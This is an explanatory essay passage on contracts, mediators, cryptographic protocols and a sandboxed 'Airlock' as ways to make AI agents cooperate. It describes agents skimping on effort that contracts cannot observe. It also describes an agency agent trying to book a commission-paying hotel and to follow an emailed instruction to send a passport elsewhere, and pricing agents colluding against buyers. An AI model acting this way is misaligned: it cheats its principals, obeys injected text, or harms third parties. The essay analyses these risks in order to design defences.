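The agents in the market could also cooperate fairly well without contracts or mediators. They already had records, neighbours and public warnings, so there was less left to gain and the burden of negotiating mattered more. CoopEval's models captured only about 7% of the possible gain without either device, so even a clumsy contract could add a lot. This difference fits the market's first 50 rounds, when contracts were furthest behind communication only. It can't explain why mediation was ahead from the start, which is probably partly due to the prompts and the ease of delegating.

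Ng and Shen's market would be a good place to test these explanations. The researchers could run it with a mediator and with a contract, each either agreed once for the whole session or negotiated separately for every trade. In all four versions, the prompts should supply a sound design without recommending its use, and the contract's penalty should grow with the size of the deal. Running each version at least ten times with several models would show whether the gaps exceed chance. If the burden of negotiating explains the gaps, a standing contract should do about as well as a standing mediator, and a mediator negotiated for every trade should do worse than both. If the standing contract still trailed, it would probably be because a mediator guarantees delivery while a contract only penalizes breach. Adding trades that need three or more parties would then test whether contracts regain their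 lead when one agent's failure can stop the exchange for everyone else.

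## What each device needs to be enforced, and whom it can harm

In CoopEval, a program enforced every contract and every mediator's rule. Agents that belong to different companies have no shared program to do this, so someone has to provide the enforcement, and contracts need a different kind than mediators do.

### What has to be in place

| Device | What it needs | A case where agents have it | A case where they lack it |
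|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Something of value to pay with | A buyer's agent pays a translation agent in dollars | Agents inside one company share a server and have no budgets of their own |
| Contract | Enough funds for the largest payment | A seller's agent deposits 500 before taking an order on which cheating would earn it 400 | An agent with 20 in its account takes delivery of goods worth 5,000 |
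| Contract | A record that shows who did what | Server logs show how many queries a data agent answered | Nobody can tell how carefully a coding agent tested its code |
| Contract | Someone who can collect | A marketplace holds both sides' deposits | An agent breaks a deal, drops its account and returns under a new name |
| Mediator | Control over the delegated action | A booking platform is the only way to reserve a table | An agent delegates its purchases but keeps the card and can buy elsewhere |
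| Mediator | A rule that everyone can inspect | The users can check which code the mediator runs | A pricing service keeps its formula secret |
| Mediator | No interest of its own | The mediator earns the same flat fee whatever it decides | A travel mediator earns a commission from some hotels |

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a case that suits a mediator. A team of agents shares a daily allowance of calls to a paid online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls. A contract would be awkward here because the agents own nothing they could pay one another with. A mediator that holds the access key can ration the calls, and no agent can get around it.

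A contract works well when a client's agent hires a coding agent from another company. A mediator could control the work only by writing the code itself, which would make it the contractor. A contract that pays when the code passes agreed tests needs only the tests and the money.

Between strangers on the open internet, collecting what a defector owes is usually the hard part, so players have to deposit the money before the deal starts. If each deposit has to be slightly more than the most anyone could gain by defecting, it would be a little over 10 in the trust game, and an agent with a hundred such deals open at once would have more than 1,000 tied up.

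### What a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if its terms don't distinguish all the circumstances that matter. This can happen because both sides know a fact but neither can prove it to a court, or because writing or enforcing a clause for an unlikely event would cost more than the clause is worth.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that such omissions can cause a loss that no rule recovers. Suppose two coding agents from different companies build a product together. Testing its own part carefully costs an agent 1 and is worth 0.75 to each of the two. An agent that tests therefore loses 0.25, although the pair gains 0.5. The records show whether an agent delivered its part, but not how well it tested it. A contract can fine an agent that doesn't deliver, but careful and careless deliveries leave the same record, so they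 lead to the same payment. An agent still gains 0.25 by skipping the testing, however large the fine.

In the general version, the world can be in one of several states, and the contract language can distinguish only some of them. The theorem covers every rule that can be written in that language, including fines, bonuses, restrictions and recommendations. It assumes that under each rule, the best joint outcome is not a Nash equilibrium in at least one possible state. Average welfare then falls short of the optimum even if the agents always reach the best equilibrium. The shortfall is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest welfare loss from a suboptimal joint choice.

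The assumption already implies that self-interested agents miss the best outcome in some states, and the theorem adds a lower limit on the resulting gap. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in two situations. In the first, a defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, as in the testing example. In the second, the evidence is clear but payments are limited, and some agent gains more by defecting than the contract can take from it. For instance, if no contract in the trust game could impose a payment difference above 8, the trustee would still gain 2 by keeping the proceeds. The theorem doesn't apply if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if there is no limit on payments tied to the right outcome. The prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 1.5 has no gap.

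A mediator can sometimes avoid the problem of evidence. If both coding agents hand their work to a mediator that runs the tests itself, nobody has to verify afterwards that the testing took place. But if only the agent that wrote the code can test it well, the mediator can't control the testing, and a contract would lack evidence of it too.

Huang and colleagues propose making the agents themselves *prosocial*, so that each maximises its own payoff plus a weight λ times everyone's total payoff. In the testing example, testing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.25 and raises the total by 0.5, so an agent with λ above 0.5 tests its code. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium in social dilemmas, provided the agents know enough to identify it.

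They also tested the idea on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models played versions of the prisoner's dilemma with an added choice between high and low effort, and contracts could not depend on that choice. In one condition, the two players negotiated a contract, and a separate model turned it into code that the simulation enforced. The table shows how often the pair reached the best joint outcome.

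| Instruction to the models | No contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 39% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With an enforced contract, the selfish models chose the visible cooperative action about 82% of the time, so they mostly kept to the contract while saving on effort. In the ordinary game, which has no effort choice, the remaining gap was only 16 percentage points and could be due to chance.

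The bottom row mainly shows that models follow instructions, because the prosocial models had been told to maximise the group's payoff. Without that instruction, four of the five behaved almost exactly like self-interested players. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation among prosocial agents collapse, and that it earns more than they do as this happens. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality before interacting, but this would require the same kind of trustworthy inspection that a mediator's users need.

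Contracts can also fail for reasons other than incomplete language. In one fishing simulation, the agents knew how the stock regrew and could have written the ideal contract, but they often set the permitted catch far too low. When the contract in force was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Enforced contracts did not raise the total catch above what the agents achieved by talking alone.

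### How a mediator can cheat

Suppose a seller's agent would accept 5 for a dataset and a buyer's agent would pay up to 10. Both report these figures to a mediator whose published rule sets the price halfway between them, at 7.5. The mediator tells the buyer that the seller wants at least 8, and charges the buyer 9. It tells the seller that the buyer will pay at most 7, and gives the seller 6. The mediator keeps the remaining 3. Both agents still gain from the trade. Although the rule is public, neither can detect the lies, because each knows only its own report and price.

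The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied this problem for auctioneers in *Credible Auctions* (2020). An auction is *credible* in their sense if the auctioneer gains nothing by breaking its rules in ways that no bidder could detect. They proved that no auction with a single round of sealed bids can be credible, earn the most possible revenue and also make it best for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) lists which auctions achieve two of the three:

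- **Second-price auction.** The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is best. But if the bids are 10 and 6, the auctioneer can claim that somebody bid 9.90 and charge the winner that.
- **First-price auction.** The winner pays its own bid, which leaves the auctioneer nothing to lie about. But bidders now gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them.
- **Ascending auction.** The price rises until one bidder is left. Honest bidding is best, and the auctioneer has no reason to invent rivals, because it doesn't know when the last bidder will give up and could lose the sale. But the auction may need a great many rounds.

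Advertising exchanges run each auction in milliseconds, so they can't wait for many rounds. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted transparency. The exchanges gave up truthful bidding for an auctioneer that bidders could trust, which suggests that distrust of the operator matters in practice. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that if the seller has private information, the first-price auction also loses its credibility, and only the ascending auction keeps it.

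Cryptography can stop an auctioneer from making up a rival bid after reading the real ones. In Ferreira and Weinberg's design, each bidder first submits its bid in a locked form that nobody can read or change, then opens it in the next round. The same step would help in the dataset example, where the mediator could lie only because it learned both figures before anyone had publicly committed to them.

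Special hardware can also help show that a mediator follows its rule. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Outsiders can verify which program is running inside. Running a language model this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduces performance by at most about 7%. Researchers have broken into such environments, for example by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses. Outsiders can also verify only which program is running, so users still have to read the rule to check whether it favours the company that wrote it.

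An honest mediator can still harm the players if its rule is bad. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) cites a game with two players and two choices each in which a poorly designed mediator can double the players' total cost compared with their worst Nash equilibrium. With more players or choices, the damage has no upper limit.

### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

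Agents that trust nobody can sometimes do the mediator's work among themselves. Each agent splits its private information into shares and sends one to each of the others. A few shares together reveal nothing. The agents then compute the mediator's answer from the shares, and each learns only the part meant for it.

How much dishonesty this tolerates depends on what tools the agents have. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, distinguish k self-interested agents, who may cheat together if it pays, from t agents whose aims nobody knows and who may be malicious. They prove for each set of tools how many agents, n, the group needs. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, add the case where messages can arrive late. For a group of ten, these conditions give:

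| What the agents have | Condition | Dishonest agents tolerated among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 3 of either kind |
| Private channels, messages may arrive late | n > 4k + 4t | 2 of either kind |
| Private channels and cryptography | n > k + 3t | 9 if all are self-interested, 3 if all are malicious |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of everyone's keys | n > k + t | 9 of either kind |

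With private channels alone, the protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the agents are dishonest, so there must be at least four agents to cope with a dishonest one. Two agents trading with each other therefore need one of the two versions that use cryptography. These versions are approximate, meaning an agent might still gain a tiny amount by cheating. The last version also needs a directory that tells the agents which key belongs to whom. As Abraham, Dolev and Halpern point out, the agents then have to trust the directory in place of the mediator.

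These results are of limited use in social dilemmas. The protocol replaces a mediator that only collects information and gives advice, so defection remains dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. To replace a mediator that acts for its users, the agents would also need joint control of the action. Ten agents might get that control with an account that pays out only if seven of them sign.

### What exists for real agents

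Some of the necessary parts are already in use. Escrow has long been used to secure funds and collection. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, do the same by holding money and releasing it when their conditions are met. But a smart contract governs only what happens on its blockchain. If payment depends on whether a hotel was clean, somebody has to report that, and the agents have to trust the report. Trusted hardware is on the market, and companies are standardizing the protocols through which agents use tools, exchange messages and pay.

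Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents deal with one another provide "agent commitment devices", such as smart contracts. They list these among the controls that organisations have to build together, because one company can't bind another company's agents. They also recommend named arbitrators, human approval for large commitments, and a delay before transactions become final. In one of their examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above $10,000. A device that makes promises unbreakable would have enforced this mistake. A cancellation period would have let the company undo it, but a seller can't rely on a promise until that period ends. A platform therefore has to choose between protecting agents from their own errors and making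 their commitments dependable.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) combines features of both devices. The working agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Before each action, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break the contract, whatever happens in response. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof isn't valid.

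In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights of hotels and a visa. The contract caps travel spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee from the start. The agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays it commission, but the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel meets the rating. Later it tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to an unknown address, and that fails too. When the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the visa office refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

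Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The guarantee assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools might do, and that the Airlock runs as designed. It doesn't ensure that the terms are sensible. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates could produce a useless trip without any breach. For matters of judgement, such as the hotel's quality, both sides agree in advance to accept a model's verdict as the truth, and a clever hotel description might mislead that model.

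This would meet most of the needs in the table at the start of this section. The money is in place beforehand, the Airlock has real control, and both sides can check its software. But the published design covers only one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues have released code and computer-checked proofs, but have not yet measured whether agents can find the required proofs quickly and cheaply enough to do useful work.

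CoopEval and Ng and Shen's market both compare contracts with mediators in simulation, and none of the work discussed here provides field data on which device works better. Tewolde lists applications in real agent markets among the steps still to come.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

Tewolde and colleagues' theorem about contracts and mediators requires only that every player gains, so it applies equally to a price cartel and a shared resource.

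Suppose two companies sell the same service, which costs 5 to provide, and each lets an AI agent set its price at 8 or 10. The 100 buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices match.

| First seller's price | Second seller asks 8 | Second seller asks 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150, 150 | 300, 0 |
| 10 | 0, 300 | 250, 250 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Asking 8 is the dominant strategy, so each earns 150, although each would earn 250 if both asked 10. Competition keeps the price down because the sellers can't trust each other to ask 10.

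A contract can remove that protection. A seller gains at most 150 by asking 8 instead of 10, so suppose the contract makes any seller who asks 8 pay the other 160. If the rival asks 10, a seller now gets 250 by asking 10 and 140 by asking 8. If the rival asks 8, the seller gets 160 by asking 10 and 150 by asking 8. Asking 10 is now better for each seller whatever the rival does. A mediator can also remove the protection by asking 10 for both sellers if both delegate to it, and 8 for a seller who delegates alone.

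The sellers gain 200 in total, and the buyers pay 200 more. If the higher price also drives some buyers away, the buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Yet this cartel would score a perfect 1 on normalised payoffs, which count only the players. Higher scores in the earlier experiments were an improvement only because those games had no outsiders.

There is some evidence that pricing software can collude without a contract or mediator. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, could not talk to one another and signed no contracts. In simulated markets, language-model agents have also settled on prices above the competitive level. Neither result shows how much worse a binding device would make the collusion,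 and Tewolde lists this among the questions he and his colleagues are still studying. Theory gives reason for concern, because collusion without a device depends on each seller expecting the others to respond to a price cut, whereas a signed contract removes the temptation to cut prices.

Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which has long made cartels fragile, but a smart contract can be enforced without a court. Ciliberto and colleagues note that binding devices can serve other harmful purposes too, such as making an agent's threats more credible.

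On the other hand, a cartel that relies on a contract or a mediator has to write down its rule, unlike sellers who merely follow each other's prices. A marketplace that records its agents' contracts could refuse any clause that makes payments depend on the price charged to outsiders. Reid and colleagues recommend that marketplaces monitor prices across all sellers and suspend agents whose prices rise together. They argue that these checks have to be mandatory, because companies profit when their agents collude and so have little reason to look. The written rule could still stay secret, since trusted hardware can prove it to the cartel's members while hiding it from everyone else. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that certain contracts should need approval or disclosure before an Airlock accepts them, but they leave open who would decide which ones.
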